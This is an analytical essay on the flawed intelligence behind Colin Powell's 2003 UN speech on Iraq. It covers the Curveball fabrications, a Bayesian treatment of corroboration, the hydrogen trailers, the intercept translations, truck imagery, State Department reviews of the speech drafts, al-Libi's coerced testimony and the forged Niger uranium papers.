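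The defector's report stayed in use after the agencies had rejected him. He had reached the DIA in February 2002 through the Washington representatives of the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown. The DIA officer who interviewed him thought he was embellishing and had been coached. The DIA's report still described him as a first-time source "considered reliable" and noted that he had passed a polygraph. In April the CIA reported that Defense HUMINT had dropped him as a suspected fabricator. In May the DIA issued a "fabrication notice" calling some of his information "pure fabrication".

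However, Defense HUMINT did not withdraw the original report or attach the notice to it, so a search would still bring up the report without any warning. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognise which reports came from the man it named, which was not always obvious. They were using his information again by July, and it appeared in both the Estimate and Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two of the meetings at which officials checked the speech, but he said nothing because he did not realise that the passage came from this defector.

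Defense HUMINT later began reissuing a fabricator's old reports with the notice attached. When the commission reported in 2005, the agencies still had no electronic record of which sources each finished paper relied on, so they could not trace every paper a bad source had affected.

### What counts as corroboration

A way of calculating with odds shows how much the number of genuine sources matters. Start with the odds that a claim is true. For each new piece of evidence, estimate how much likelier that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. This figure is called the likelihood ratio. Multiply the odds by it:

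new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the odds that mobile germ factories exist start at 1 to 1, and an informant is four times as likely to report them if they exist as if they do not. The ratio is only an illustration, and it already allows for the chance that he is lying.

- Four independent informants multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 × 4. The result is 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6 per cent.
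- One informant who tells the story four times multiplies them by four only once. The result is 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.
- A fabricator, who would tell the same story whether or not it was true, multiplies them by one. The odds stay even.

Repeated reports from one source add little because someone who has invented a factory will describe it again when asked. A second report is about equally likely whether the first was true or a lie, so its likelihood ratio is close to one. Curveball's almost 100 reports were useful in giving him more chances to contradict himself, but they did not carry the weight of reports from 100 separate witnesses.

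The same calculation applies to Powell's four sources. If all four had been independent and worth a factor of four each, the odds would have been 256 to 1. Removing the defector, as the DIA's notice required, leaves 64 to 1. Removing the civil engineer leaves 16 to 1, and removing Curveball leaves 4 to 1. The remaining odds depend entirely on a man who had described a protein plant and probably did not deserve a factor of four. Contrary evidence lowers the odds in the same way. Suppose a wall across Curveball's route was five times as likely if his story was invented as if it was true. The 4 to 1 odds from his account alone would then fall to 4 to 5, a probability of 44 per cent. By setting aside the image of the wall, the analysts in effect treated it as equally likely either way.

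In December 2002 an aide to the CIA's deputy director listed the reasons to believe Curveball. Besides the technical detail, the aide gave four, and each was weaker than it looked.

Technical intelligence had confirmed that facilities Curveball described existed. A CIA analyst told the Senate committee that finding his sites on satellite images "looked like more corroboration", although the images showed no sign of the mobile plants. But a real engineer who lied about his work would still name real places. A CIA officer who distrusted Curveball argued at the time that this evidence proved only that he had been to a location, not that he knew of any germ work there.

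American contractors reproduced Curveball's design and found that "it works". Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons expert at the University of Maryland, wrote that this remark in the commission's report raised unanswered questions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?*. Whatever the contractors built, their success showed only that Iraq could have made such a plant. Analysts of the tubes had likewise mistaken evidence of what Iraq could do for evidence of what it had done.

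The aide's third ground was better. UN inspectors had found Iraqi documents that mentioned "mobile fermentation". Iraqi officials had discussed the idea in 1987, according to the annexes to the Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents* (BW stands for biological warfare), but the head of the bacteria programme rejected it and chose to build Al Hakam instead. The documents were independent of Curveball and made his story more plausible, but they were not evidence that Iraq had built mobile laboratories.

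The last ground was the civil engineer's single report.

The aide also noted that several intelligence services had met in 2001 and judged the core of Curveball's reporting reliable. They were all judging the same man's story, so their agreement did not provide a second source. One service had recently reaffirmed its view but would not reveal whether it had sources of its own. Germany's agreement about the mobile factories added no evidence, since the Germans had supplied the claim.

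The analysts' expectations also made Curveball's story easier to believe. An INR analyst told the Senate committee that specialists already thought germ programmes around the world were moving from large fixed plants to small mobile ones, and called this "a built-in bias". Analysts who believed Curveball because his story matched their expectations, and then treated his story as further support for those expectations, were counting the same belief twice.

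### Djerf al-Nadaf

UN inspectors searched Djerf al-Nadaf on 8 February 2003, three days after Powell's speech. They found a seed warehouse, and their samples showed no trace of biological agents. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group went there six times. Curveball had said the trailers drove in through doors at the ends of the building, but the searchers found unbroken sheet metal, with no sign that anyone had removed doors and covered the gaps. By 1997, the year a production unit was supposedly there, block walls two metres high stood around three sides of the building and would have kept vehicles out.

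The searchers looked at the other five sites he had named as locations of the plants. The most likely match for one site had doorways too low for the trailers he had described. Two others had enough room but no evidence of a germ plant, and employees at a fourth, a rail yard, denied that it had ever hidden unusual rail cars. Looters had destroyed the fifth. The searchers also traced and questioned more than sixty people with possible links to the story, and none supported it. Some were evasive, and the warehouse at Djerf al-Nadaf had been altered somewhat in 1999, so the searchers did not treat the denials alone as proof.

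They also learned why so much of the story had checked out. The seed project was real, and Curveball had worked in the same office as the engineers he named, who had worked on both the project and the protein equipment at Al Hakam. The engineers had considered a mobile seed plant before deciding on fixed ones. But none of the supposed designers knew him, and his supervisors said the office had dismissed him in 1995, the year he claimed its secret programme began. He was also not in Iraq in 1998, when his twelve colleagues supposedly died.

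### The two trailers

Two trailers recovered in the spring of 2003 briefly seemed to confirm Curveball's account. In April, Kurdish forces handed the Americans a trailer carrying a steel reactor vessel, tanks, compressors and a large water chiller. In May, American troops found a second, incomplete trailer at the al-Kindi research establishment in Mosul.

Several teams examined the trailers and disagreed. A field team thought the first trailer could support a small biological process but could not rule out a chemical one. Another military team judged that it was probably the latest version of the plants the informants had described. The CIA showed photographs to Curveball, who recognised some of the equipment. Three CIA analysts then went to Iraq and accepted the second team's conclusion, one of them partly because the trailer resembled what Curveball had reported.

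On 25 and 26 May, nine engineers and scientists examined both trailers pipe by pipe, and on 27 May they sent a summary of their findings. The Jefferson Project's *Technical Engineering Exploitation Report of Iraqi Suspect BW-Associated Trailers* (2003), their full account, concludes that the system could not serve as a mobile biological plant as it stood, and that it was most likely meant for a chemical reaction that gave off a gas.

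The CIA and DIA published the opposite conclusion on 28 May. Their paper, reproduced in USINFO's *CIA Report Details Iraqi Mobile Biological Weapons Labs* (2003), calls the trailers the "strongest evidence to date" of a hidden germ programme. Staff at al-Kindi had explained that the trailers made hydrogen for artillery weather balloons, which the two agencies described as a plausible cover story. The agencies attributed the differences between the trailers and Curveball's account to improved designs, and the negative tests for germ agents to thorough cleaning. They cited Curveball's recognition of the photographs as support, although a source cannot corroborate his own account.

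Several of their arguments did not depend on Curveball. They took the equipment for capturing exhaust gas as a sign that Iraq wanted to hide what it was making. They thought the sodium azide and urea found in preliminary tests did not support the hydrogen explanation. They also thought the machine was too large and inefficient for filling weather balloons, when compact generators were on the market. The nine experts noted that making hydrogen in it would carry a serious risk of explosion. But it was far worse suited to growing bacteria in bulk, which requires a sterile vessel, a way to stir or aerate the contents, and instruments to monitor them. The reactor had no steam supply for sterilising, no stirrer and no sight glass. The trailer collected its exhaust gas in five cylinders. A bacterial culture that needed air would have filled them in 45 minutes, so a day's run would have used about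 160 cylinders.

Hydrogen production explained these features much better. Sodium hydroxide, aluminium powder and water react to give off hydrogen and a lot of heat, which accounts for the chiller. The survey group found aluminium hydroxide, which the reaction leaves behind, at the bottom of the reactor. The trailer also had spark-resistant lights, a lightning arrestor and a vent that rose above the vehicle, all sensible precautions for a light, flammable gas. Al-Kindi's records included the original contract and complaints from the Republican Guard's artillery that the trailer was too bulky and not rugged enough. The two agencies had considered it suspicious that Iraq had not declared the system to the UN, but the survey group found a hydrogen production station in al-Kindi's declaration of December 2002. The group judged that Iraq had almost certainly built both trailers to make hydrogen.

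### The recall and the confession

By the end of October 2003, the CIA analysts who had investigated Curveball's story in Iraq believed it was "all false", but some of their colleagues and managers continued to defend him. The CIA's inspector general later found three causes of the delay in giving up his story: senior managers wanted the survey group to finish first, the agency was still trying to question Curveball, and its biological weapons analysts disagreed sharply. Analysts also told the commission that managers worried about how a retreat would look to the agency's leaders and the rest of the government. In January 2004, travel records convinced most of his defenders that the story was false.

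The CIA first questioned Curveball in March 2004, more than four years after he began reporting. He could not explain the wall at Djerf al-Nadaf. In May the CIA declared his reporting fabricated and recalled it, telling recipients to stop using it. It suspected that he had lied to get permanent asylum and found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress had prompted him to lie.

The television programme *60 Minutes* made Curveball's identity public in November 2007 (National Security Archive, 2007). In a 2012 BBC interview, he admitted that he had made up all the crucial evidence (RNZ, *US source admits lying over Iraq's WMDs*, 2012).

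The Germans blamed the Americans for much of what went wrong. Five senior BND officials told the Los Angeles Times, for *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, that Curveball had never claimed to make germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. This is hard to reconcile with the American record, which describes him managing a plant and witnessing a fatal production accident. Two rounds of translation might explain some of the difference, and the officials also had their own service's reputation to protect. The Defense HUMINT officer responsible for the reports made a similar statement to the Senate committee in December 2003, but withdrew it a month later, explaining that he had misread some of the reports in haste.

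## Intercepts, satellite photographs and the clearing of the speech

The germ factories Curveball described never existed, but the recordings and satellite photographs that Powell showed the Council were genuine. Iraqi officers did have the recorded conversations, and trucks did stand beside the photographed bunkers. American officials interpreted this material, and for several exhibits an innocent explanation fitted about as well as theirs. Some of Powell's own analysts had told him this before he spoke.

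### One verb in a recording

In Powell's second tape, an officer at Republican Guard headquarters gives instructions to an officer in the field on 30 January 2003. In Powell's version, headquarters had sent a message "to clean out all of the areas, the scrap areas, the abandoned areas", and the officer added, "Make sure there is nothing there." The Intercept's *Lie After Lie* (2018) compares this with the State Department's own translation, in which the message is "to inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas". That translation contains neither the order to clean out the areas nor the instruction to make sure nothing was there.

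An army hiding chemical shells might well tell its units to clean out their dumps, while an army that had none, or that wanted to find any leftovers before the inspectors did, would tell them to search. Powell had just reminded the ministers that on 20 January, after the discovery of the twelve empty warheads, Iraq had promised to look for more. An order to inspect scrap areas ten days later is what we would expect if Iraq was keeping that promise. Powell's wording made the tape evidence of concealment, but with the verb "inspect" it is about as likely to come from a government that was complying as from one that was cheating, so it should barely change the odds that Iraq was cheating.

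The Iraq Survey Group later learned that on 25 January, days before the call, Husam Amin, who ran the Iraqi office that dealt with the inspectors, had told Republican Guard commanders to sign statements that their units held no prohibited weapons. He said the government would hold them responsible if UNMOVIC found any. Commanders then set up committees to make sure nothing remained. This explains the search, but it is still suspicious that in both versions the headquarters officer tells the other to destroy the message because he does not want anyone to see it. The Intercept's comparison leaves that line out. The officer might have said it because he was embarrassed about possible leftovers or because he had something to hide.

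The Intercept calls Powell's rendering a fabrication and says he knowingly deceived the Council. Its evidence of his intent is Bob Woodward's book *Plan of Attack*, which recounts that Powell decided to add his own interpretation of the intercepts to the rehearsed script and put them in the worst light. This is good evidence that he embellished on purpose, but much weaker evidence that he thought the accusation false, since he may have believed he was spelling out what the officers meant. Either way, the ministers heard Powell's inference presented as an Iraqi officer's words.

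Efforts to protect sources also distorted the transcript of another tape. In the call of 26 November 2002, a colonel worries about a "modified vehicle" from al-Kindi, a research establishment that had once worked on long-range missiles. INR, the State Department's intelligence office, reviewed drafts of the speech in two memos, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) reprints with deletions. INR's analysts thought the vehicle was more likely to be equipment for anti-aircraft missiles, which UN resolutions did not ban. Two days before the speech, they objected that officials had removed identifying details from the transcript to protect sources and methods, and that the shortened text now pointed towards long-range missiles. They still considered the tape virtually conclusive evidence that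 the Iraqis were hiding a prohibited vehicle, presumably one connected with a breach of the UN's oil-for-food programme, which controlled what Iraq could buy.

### The trucks at the bunkers

Powell's clearest photographs of supposed chemical weapons came from the Taji depot. He said a truck parked by one bunker was a decontamination vehicle, "a signature item", which would wash down people and equipment if a shell leaked. A second photograph showed UN vehicles arriving and the truck gone, which he took as a sign that Iraq had cleaned out the bunkers before the inspection.

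Blix replied in his report to the Council on 14 February. He commented on this one case because his inspectors knew the Taji depot. Iraq had declared it and would certainly have expected a visit, and the two photographs were taken several weeks apart. He said the movement of munitions could as easily have been routine as an attempt to remove banned weapons before an inspection. He claimed only that the photographs were not enough to decide the question, not that Taji was innocent.

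INR had raised the same difficulty two weeks earlier. Its analysts supported much of the chemical section, but noted that the "decontamination vehicles" were water trucks, which have legitimate uses. At another site, whose name is redacted in the published memo, Iraq had told UNMOVIC that the activity was an exercise with conventional explosives. INR thought this might be true, because a fire-safety truck is commonly present at such exercises. Jørn Siljeholm, a Norwegian inspector, told the Associated Press in March 2003 that whenever his colleagues followed American information to a supposed decontamination vehicle, they found a water truck or a fire engine.

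A truck works as a signature of chemical weapons only if it rarely appears where there are none. American analysts had seen one distinctive type, which they called the Samarra truck, with Iraqi chemical shipments in the 1980s and the Gulf War, so they had a fair idea of how often it accompanied chemical shells. They had no comparable estimate for ordinary ammunition, which can also catch fire and so might need the same kind of truck nearby.

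Powell's account of Al-Musayyib, a depot south of Baghdad, went beyond the intelligence in three places, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. He said Iraq had used the site for at least three years to move chemical weapons from factories to the field. The photographs showed possible chemical shipments only in the spring of 2002, and State Department speechwriters had based the longer period on a CIA remark that evidence of movement went back to 1999. He said a human source confirmed the movement "at that time", but the source's report covered August to November. He also said Iraq had scraped off the topsoil to conceal years of chemical activity. The imagery report behind this claim said such grading could hide evidence but was also a common fire precaution at ammunition depots.

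After the war, the government's imagery agency reexamined Al-Musayyib, using the searchers' inspections and interviews with the site's former commanders. It concluded that the photographs showed conventional maintenance and logistics.

Before the speech, analysts at the imagery agency had disagreed about one of Powell's "housecleaning" pictures. It showed a line of trucks at a vaccine institute in Amiriyah on 25 November 2002, two days before inspections resumed, and Powell said analysts almost never saw such a thing there. One analyst had gone back through older photographs and thought the traffic was routine, and several colleagues in his branch agreed. The analyst responsible for Amiriyah did his own review and still found it unusual. The first analyst raised the matter informally with his supervisors but let it drop because the disagreement seemed small. He was surprised to hear the claim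 in the speech, and he told the committee that the agency had no way to get an independent review when analysts could not agree. The agency's official position remained that the trucks were unusual.

### More passes, more trucks

The American estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons also depended mostly on the Samarra trucks. Until 2002 the agencies had judged that Iraq held between 10 and 100 tons of chemical agent and might be able to make more. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate raised this to between 100 and 500 tons, and stated that Iraq had resumed production and added much of the stockpile in the previous year.

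The *Case Study* sets out the reasoning behind the change. Analysts saw Samarra trucks in photographs of about eleven depots and concluded that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. They inferred from the number being moved that the weapons must already be in the army's supply system. This in turn led them to conclude that Iraq must have restarted production within the past year. Each inference depended on the one before, but the analysts did not carry the doubt forward. Even if each was 80 per cent likely given the previous one, the last would be only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent likely, which is too low to justify stating it as fact.

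Another possible cause of the apparent increase in shipments was that the United States had begun to take more photographs. Until 2000, satellite coverage of Iraq mainly supported the aircraft patrolling the no-fly zones. Coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled in 2001 and 2002, and began to expand further in March 2002, the month analysts began to notice the shipments.

Suppose trucks always visit a depot on one day in ten. A satellite that passes on 10 different days will photograph them about once, and one that passes on 20 days will photograph them about twice. The number of sightings doubles, although the trucks still appear in a tenth of the pictures. The distortion is worse for a place that analysts had hardly looked at before. The chance of seeing no trucks is 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9) with two passes but about 12 per cent with 20, so a depot that was in use all along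 can seem newly active.

Analysts can correct for extra satellite coverage by comparing the share of pictures that show trucks, but only at sites with enough older pictures to give a baseline. American satellites had seldom photographed Al-Musayyib before March 2002, because nobody had linked it to chemical or biological weapons, so analysts could not tell whether its traffic had grown. The commission wrote that the apparent growth "may have been due, at least in part" to the extra coverage, but it had no figures to show how large a part.

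It is less clear why nobody corrected for the change. One analyst told the Senate committee that regular meetings between collectors and analysts let analysts judge whether they were seeing more activity or just more collection. Other analysts said they had not noticed an increase in collection. Meanwhile, some of the same agencies' assessments cited increased Iraqi activity after 2000 as a reason for alarm.

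The other evidence for the chemical estimate was thin. One defector had also described a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts recognised this as absurd but kept the parts of his story that sounded possible. Another source reported a castor-oil factory that could make the nerve agent sarin. Castor beans yield ricin, a different poison, and analysts read the report as if he had meant both. A CIA analyst told the commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons "was built on the BW [biological weapons] confidence", which Curveball's inventions had helped create. American collectors also questioned their sources on the assumption that Iraq had the weapons. The Senate committee's staff read the official lists of questions on Iraqi weapons and found none about whether Iraq had any.

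### Clearing the speech

The speech began as a reply to Iraq's declaration of December 2002. The White House's National Security Council (NSC) asked the CIA for a presentation, found that the first version lacked detail, and had an intelligence officer rewrite it as a speech. On 24 January, the NSC again asked for more because it thought the nuclear case was weak. Four days later, the officer learned that Powell would deliver the speech to the UN. Powell and his staff then spent several days at CIA headquarters going through the text with analysts.

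State Department officials said that Powell's one rule for this work was that the speech should use nothing that came from only one source. But a CIA analyst and another CIA official who took part told the Senate committee that they knew of no such instruction.

INR sent its first memo on 31 January. Its analysts marked each claim in the draft with up to five stars, with five for a "smoking gun" and one for something plausible but not strong, and added the word "weak" where the evidence fell short. They said they were grading analytic merit and not persuasive power. They called 38 items weak or unsubstantiated, and the drafters removed or changed 28 of them. Some examples show what this did and did not achieve:

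| Claim in the draft | What INR thought | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on a prisoner's arm show germ experiments | Not compelling | Cut, though Powell kept the charge of experiments |
| Terrorists could collect germ weapons in Baghdad | Unlikely unless the government was about to fall | Cut |
| An intercept about the aluminium tubes | Out of context and highly misleading | Not played |
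| Twelve experts under house arrest and 70 in prison | Highly questionable | Kept for the twelve |
| A false death certificate for a scientist | Weak, and inspectors might question it | Kept |
| Secret files driven around in cars | Highly questionable | Kept |
| A missile brigade hiding germ warheads | Highly questionable | Kept |

INR's analysts wrote on 3 February that the new draft was "vastly improved". They still objected to the claims about files in cars and the missile brigade, and to the comparison of the tubes with American rockets, but all three stayed in the speech. They also disliked how often Powell would say "we know" about something an informant had reported. Officials had told them that some of these passages would change, but that claims with several corroborating reports would remain. INR replied that in Iraq "'multiple corroboration' hardly guarantees authenticity of information".

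The claim about the missile brigade did not meet even that standard. Powell told the Council that "we know from sources" that the brigade was moving germ warheads around western Iraq and hiding them in palm groves. The CIA could give the Senate committee only one supporting report, dated 11 January 2003. INR could only advise on whether the speech was accurate. The CIA made the decision, although its informants had supplied many of the disputed claims. The intelligence officer who had drafted the speech said that the CIA agreed with everything in the final version.

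For most of the surviving claims, nobody outside government can reconstruct the argument. The CIA refused to give the Senate its working drafts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq*, the Senate committee's Republican majority did not ask for a document of more than 40 pages that set out the case Vice President Dick Cheney's office wanted Powell to make.

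The review caught some bad material. In the CIA's early draft, Powell was to say that rolling a tube under his hand on the table would deform it. Energy Department engineers called this false for aluminium 3.3 millimetres thick. But new errors also got in. Powell said that Iraq was trying to make magnets of the same weight as those in its old centrifuges. The weights matched, but the old magnets of that weight were made of a stronger material. In the old centrifuges, magnets made of the alloy Iraq was now seeking had weighed more than twice as much.

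INR was sceptical about details but shared the main assumption. Its analysts gave five stars to the passages on Iraq's past deception and unanswered questions about germ weapons, and did not challenge the mobile laboratories. They saw an even chance that Iraq's stock of germ weapons included smallpox, although they found no solid evidence that Iraq had researched using it as a weapon. Because this kind of review checks a speech against intelligence reports, it can find a sentence that goes further than its source, but it will pass one that accurately repeats a false report. Powell's statement that Saddam Hussein had authorised commanders to use chemical weapons survived because it matched the reports. The Iraq Survey Group later found that the reported "red line" around Baghdad was part of a conventional defence plan.

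### The doubts that stopped on the way

The CIA knew much more about Curveball than it told Powell. The day before the speech, the American specialist who had met him sent his objections to the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force. The deputy chief invited him to talk it over, but added that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". He told the Senate committee that he knew only what he had read in the newspapers and was trying to calm a friend. The specialist said the deputy chief told him that evening that the speech was too far along for changes, but the deputy chief did not remember saying so. He thought the CIA's germ-weapons analysts had already heard the objections many times, and he took no further action. George Tenet, the CIA's director, later agreed that Powell should have been told.

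Most of these failures could have happened without anyone wanting to deceive. The imagery analyst thought his dispute was too small to push. The deputy chief thought somebody else had dealt with the problem. INR wrote separate comments on the terrorism section, but nobody gave them to the CIA, which was checking that section. Still, people who expected a war whatever the evidence showed had less reason to press their doubts.

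### The prisoner's story

Near the end of his speech, Powell cited a senior terrorist who had said that Iraq trained al-Qaeda members in chemical and biological weapons. The man was Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, a Libyan who had run a training camp in Afghanistan. Pakistani forces captured him in late 2001, and the CIA sent him to Egypt for interrogation in early 2002.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) records what al-Libi said after he returned to American custody. By his account, his foreign interrogators asked about al-Qaeda's connections with Iraq, which he said he knew nothing about. When they did not like his answers, they shut him in a box about 50 centimetres square for about 17 hours, then knocked him down and punched him for 15 minutes. He made up a story about al-Qaeda members who went to Iraq to learn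 about nuclear weapons, using the names of real people so that he could remember it. When the interrogators later asked about biological weapons, he had trouble inventing a story.

In February 2002, a year before the speech, DIA analysts noted that al-Libi could not say which Iraqis were involved, what materials they had used or where the training took place. They wrote that he might not know, but was more likely misleading his questioners with stories that would keep their interest. They also thought Saddam Hussein was unlikely to help an Islamist group he could not control. In a January 2003 paper, the CIA added that al-Libi was not in a position to know whether any training had happened.

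None of this was in the speech. Powell's chief of staff, Lawrence Wilkerson, has since said that Powell cut most of the terrorism section, then restored material after Tenet told him what a captured al-Qaeda leader had revealed. Wilkerson said nobody mentioned the DIA's doubts or the conditions of the interrogation. This is a later recollection, and Wilkerson came to regret his part in the speech.

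Al-Libi withdrew the story in January 2004, and the CIA soon recalled the reports that contained it. His retraction may be unreliable, since he had as much reason to please his new questioners as his old ones. But the DIA's objections did not depend on it, and the Senate committee reported that no evidence of such training had turned up after the war.

The committee's 2004 report had been much less critical of this part of the speech. It found that the CIA had vetted the terrorism section carefully, and that the section did not differ significantly from the agency's published assessments. The CIA had produced 64 reports to support it. The checkers could confirm that al-Libi had said what Powell attributed to him. For the ministers, the important facts were that, by his own account, he had said it under torture, and that another American agency thought he was probably lying.

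### Whether anyone pushed the analysts

The first American inquiries found no political pressure behind the errors on weapons. The Senate committee's chairman, Pat Roberts, repeatedly asked anyone who had felt pressure to come forward. None of the analysts questioned by the committee's staff said that pressure had changed a judgement about Iraqi weapons, and analysts gave the WMD Commission the same answer. The one man who came forward at a Senate hearing said that an under secretary of state had berated him for disputing a speech on Cuban germ weapons, and had later tried to have him moved.

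Analysts came under pressure over Iraq's ties to al-Qaeda. The CIA's ombudsman, who hears complaints about politicised analysis, told the Senate committee that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than any he had seen in 32 years at the agency. A Pentagon office under Douglas Feith wrote its own analysis of the ties, including a slide criticising the intelligence agencies' methods. The office left the slide out when it briefed Tenet in August 2002 and then, without telling him, put it back when it briefed White House officials in September. The CIA's analysts altered some text after meeting Feith's staff but kept their judgement that the evidence did not establish an operational alliance.

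Neither inquiry had examined how officials used the intelligence. The WMD Commission, also called the Silberman-Robb Commission, had no authority to do so, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had left the question to a second phase. That phase ended four years later with the committee's report *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008), which compared five major speeches, including Powell's, with the intelligence available at the time.

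The committee found that intelligence had generally supported the statements about biological weapons and a revived nuclear programme, although officials had not mentioned the disagreements over the nuclear case. Statements made before the October 2002 Estimate about chemical production had left out the agencies' uncertainty. The committee was most critical of the statements about al-Qaeda, concluding that the intelligence did not substantiate the suggestions by Bush and Powell that Iraq had a partnership with the group or had trained it to use weapons.

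The committee approved the report by ten votes to five. Four of the Republicans who opposed it, led by Christopher Bond, called it a waste of time and accused Democrats of cherry-picking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*. They complained that the officials it criticised had no chance to respond, and that the committee had not examined the Democrats' own pre-war statements, which often sounded like the administration's. The complaint about the officials was a fair procedural one. The Democrats' statements are evidence that the intelligence sounded alarming to people with no wish to help Bush, but they have no bearing on whether Powell's statements matched it.

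Britain's inquiries could examine both the intelligence and the government's use of it. Lord Butler's review of July 2004 found no deliberate distortion in the intelligence assessments, but it found that the government's public dossier of September 2002 had made claims that went as far as the intelligence allowed and had left out warnings about how thin that intelligence was. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry reported in 2016 that Tony Blair's office had not improperly influenced the dossier's text, but that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. It also found that neither the intelligence committee nor ministers had ever seriously examined the possibility that Iraq had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

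Scholars disagree about how much an absence of orders proves. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006) that politics was not the main cause of the intelligence failure. The intelligence services of countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had weapons, and American analysts had believed it under President Clinton. The analysts also resisted pressure over al-Qaeda, where it was strongest. Jervis thought they went wrong because Iraq's past behaviour made the conclusion so plausible, though he allowed that the political atmosphere discouraged second thoughts and made them too certain. Several of those foreign services, however, had been reading Curveball's reports.

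Paul Pillar had been the senior American intelligence officer for the Middle East, and so had his own record to defend. In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006) he argued that the administration had decided on war first and used intelligence to justify it. He compared its influence on analysts to a strong wind that always blows one way. This influence didn't require anyone to give an order, and he thought that asking analysts whether anyone had directly pressured them would reveal only the crudest interference.

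Extra satellite coverage began in March 2002, and analysts came to believe in late spring that the trucks were carrying chemical weapons. Cheney declared in August that there was no doubt about Iraq's weapons, so the order of events fits an honest misreading better than a response to his speech. But Bush had named Iraq as part of an "axis of evil" in January, and the extra coverage itself reflected the government's growing interest in Iraq. The dates don't show whether analysts changed their view because the photographs changed or because they expected to find something different in them.

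## The Niger uranium documents and the sites inspectors visited

Most of the people who checked Powell's claims before he spoke worked for the U.S. government. The UN's inspectors were independent of it, and in the winter of 2002–2003 they received American and British material that they could test themselves. The IAEA got documents about a supposed uranium sale, and UNMOVIC got tips about where Iraq was said to be hiding weapons.

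### Reports of 500 tons

Between October 2001 and March 2002, a foreign intelligence service, since identified as Italy's, sent the CIA three reports about a deal between Niger and Iraq. According to the last report, Niger had agreed to supply 500 tons of uranium a year. American officials took this to mean yellowcake, a concentrate made from uranium ore, and a White House draft estimated that each weapon would need about ten tons. Some CIA analysts came to think that such a purchase would be better evidence of a nuclear weapons program than tubes or magnets, which have ordinary uses, because they knew of nothing Iraq could do with uranium except make a bomb.

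The deal was also implausible. Iraq already held about 550 tons of yellowcake and low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA checked once a year, so buying more made sense mainly if Iraq wanted a supply the inspectors did not know about. The CIA's source had named two mines, but one was flooded and French authorities controlled the other.

In February 2002 the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger to ask about a reported deal to sell uranium to Iraq. A former prime minister told him that he knew of no such contract. The former prime minister also recalled that an Iraqi delegation came in June 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations". He took this to mean uranium sales and said he let the subject drop. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, thought Wilson's findings supported its view that Niger was unlikely to sell uranium to Iraq. Most other analysts thought they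 made the original reports of a deal slightly more credible.

In the October 2002 Estimate, the agencies wrote that Iraq was "vigorously trying to procure" uranium and mentioned a deal with Niger for up to 500 tons, but they left the claim out of their key judgments. INR called the reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". When editors rearranged the document, they accidentally moved this dissent into an annex about the aluminium tubes, about 60 pages from the passage it disputed.

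Britain had already published the claim, without naming Niger, in its dossier of 24 September. The CIA had told the British that it doubted the reporting. The British replied that they had corroboration but did not share it, according to an April 2003 CIA chronology in the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*.

### In the president's speech but not in Powell's

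In October 2002 Tenet had the claim removed from a speech Bush was to give in Cincinnati. He told the White House that the president "should not be a fact witness on this issue". On 28 January 2003 Bush made the claim anyway, in his State of the Union address, and attributed it to the British government.

The need to protect secret sources helped put the uranium claim in the 2003 State of the Union address. A CIA manager and a White House official discussed the sentence by telephone, and both told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that they had talked only about how to avoid exposing sources, not about whether the reports were credible. They settled on citing the British dossier because it was already public, although CIA director George Tenet's deputy had told senators in October 2002 that the British had "stretched" on this point. Tenet received a draft the day before the address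 and did not read it.

Powell left uranium out of his speech eight days later. The CIA's chronology attributes this to doubts the agency raised while checking the speech. The Senate committee found that the claim had never been in any draft, and that Powell and a White House aide had asked about it but did not want it after hearing from a CIA analyst. Both accounts can be true if the doubts came up early enough. But the claim was still under consideration on 3 February, when the CIA asked a second foreign service for a copy of a 1999 uranium contract in case Powell could use it, and the service did not have one.

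### The papers from Rome

By then the State Department had held copies of a supposed contract for almost four months. An Italian magazine journalist took them to the American embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002 and asked the embassy to authenticate them. Her source wanted 15,000 euros for their publication.

INR's Iraq nuclear analyst was immediately suspicious of the documents because one of them described a joint military campaign by Iraq, Iran and others against the world's major powers, run from Niger's embassy in Rome. That document bore the same odd stamp as the uranium papers. The analyst offered copies to the other agencies, and a CIA officer apparently picked up a set and filed it in a vault. The CIA's analysts did not ask for copies because the Italian service had already sent what it called the "verbatim text" of the agreement. They got copies on 16 January, three days after the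 INR analyst had written that the purchase agreement "probably is a hoax".

The IAEA had been asking for evidence since September 2002, according to Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium*. It asked again on 6 January 2003, after the State Department publicly accused Iraq of hiding an attempt to buy uranium from Niger. INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, urged officials to release the actual documents. The CIA cleared "the information" for the inspectors, and officials read this as permission to hand over the documents. The IAEA received them on 4 February, with a warning that the Americans could not confirm the reports and had "questions regarding some specific claims".

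Jacques Baute, who ran the agency's Iraq team, and his colleagues needed only a few hours to see that the papers were fake, as Prospect reported. They found several kinds of error:

- A letter dated 10 October 2000 carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left that post years earlier.
- The agreement cited an out-of-date law as its legal authority.
- One paper placed a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.
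- The letterheads, stamps and spelling were wrong, and so were the titles of some officials and government bodies.
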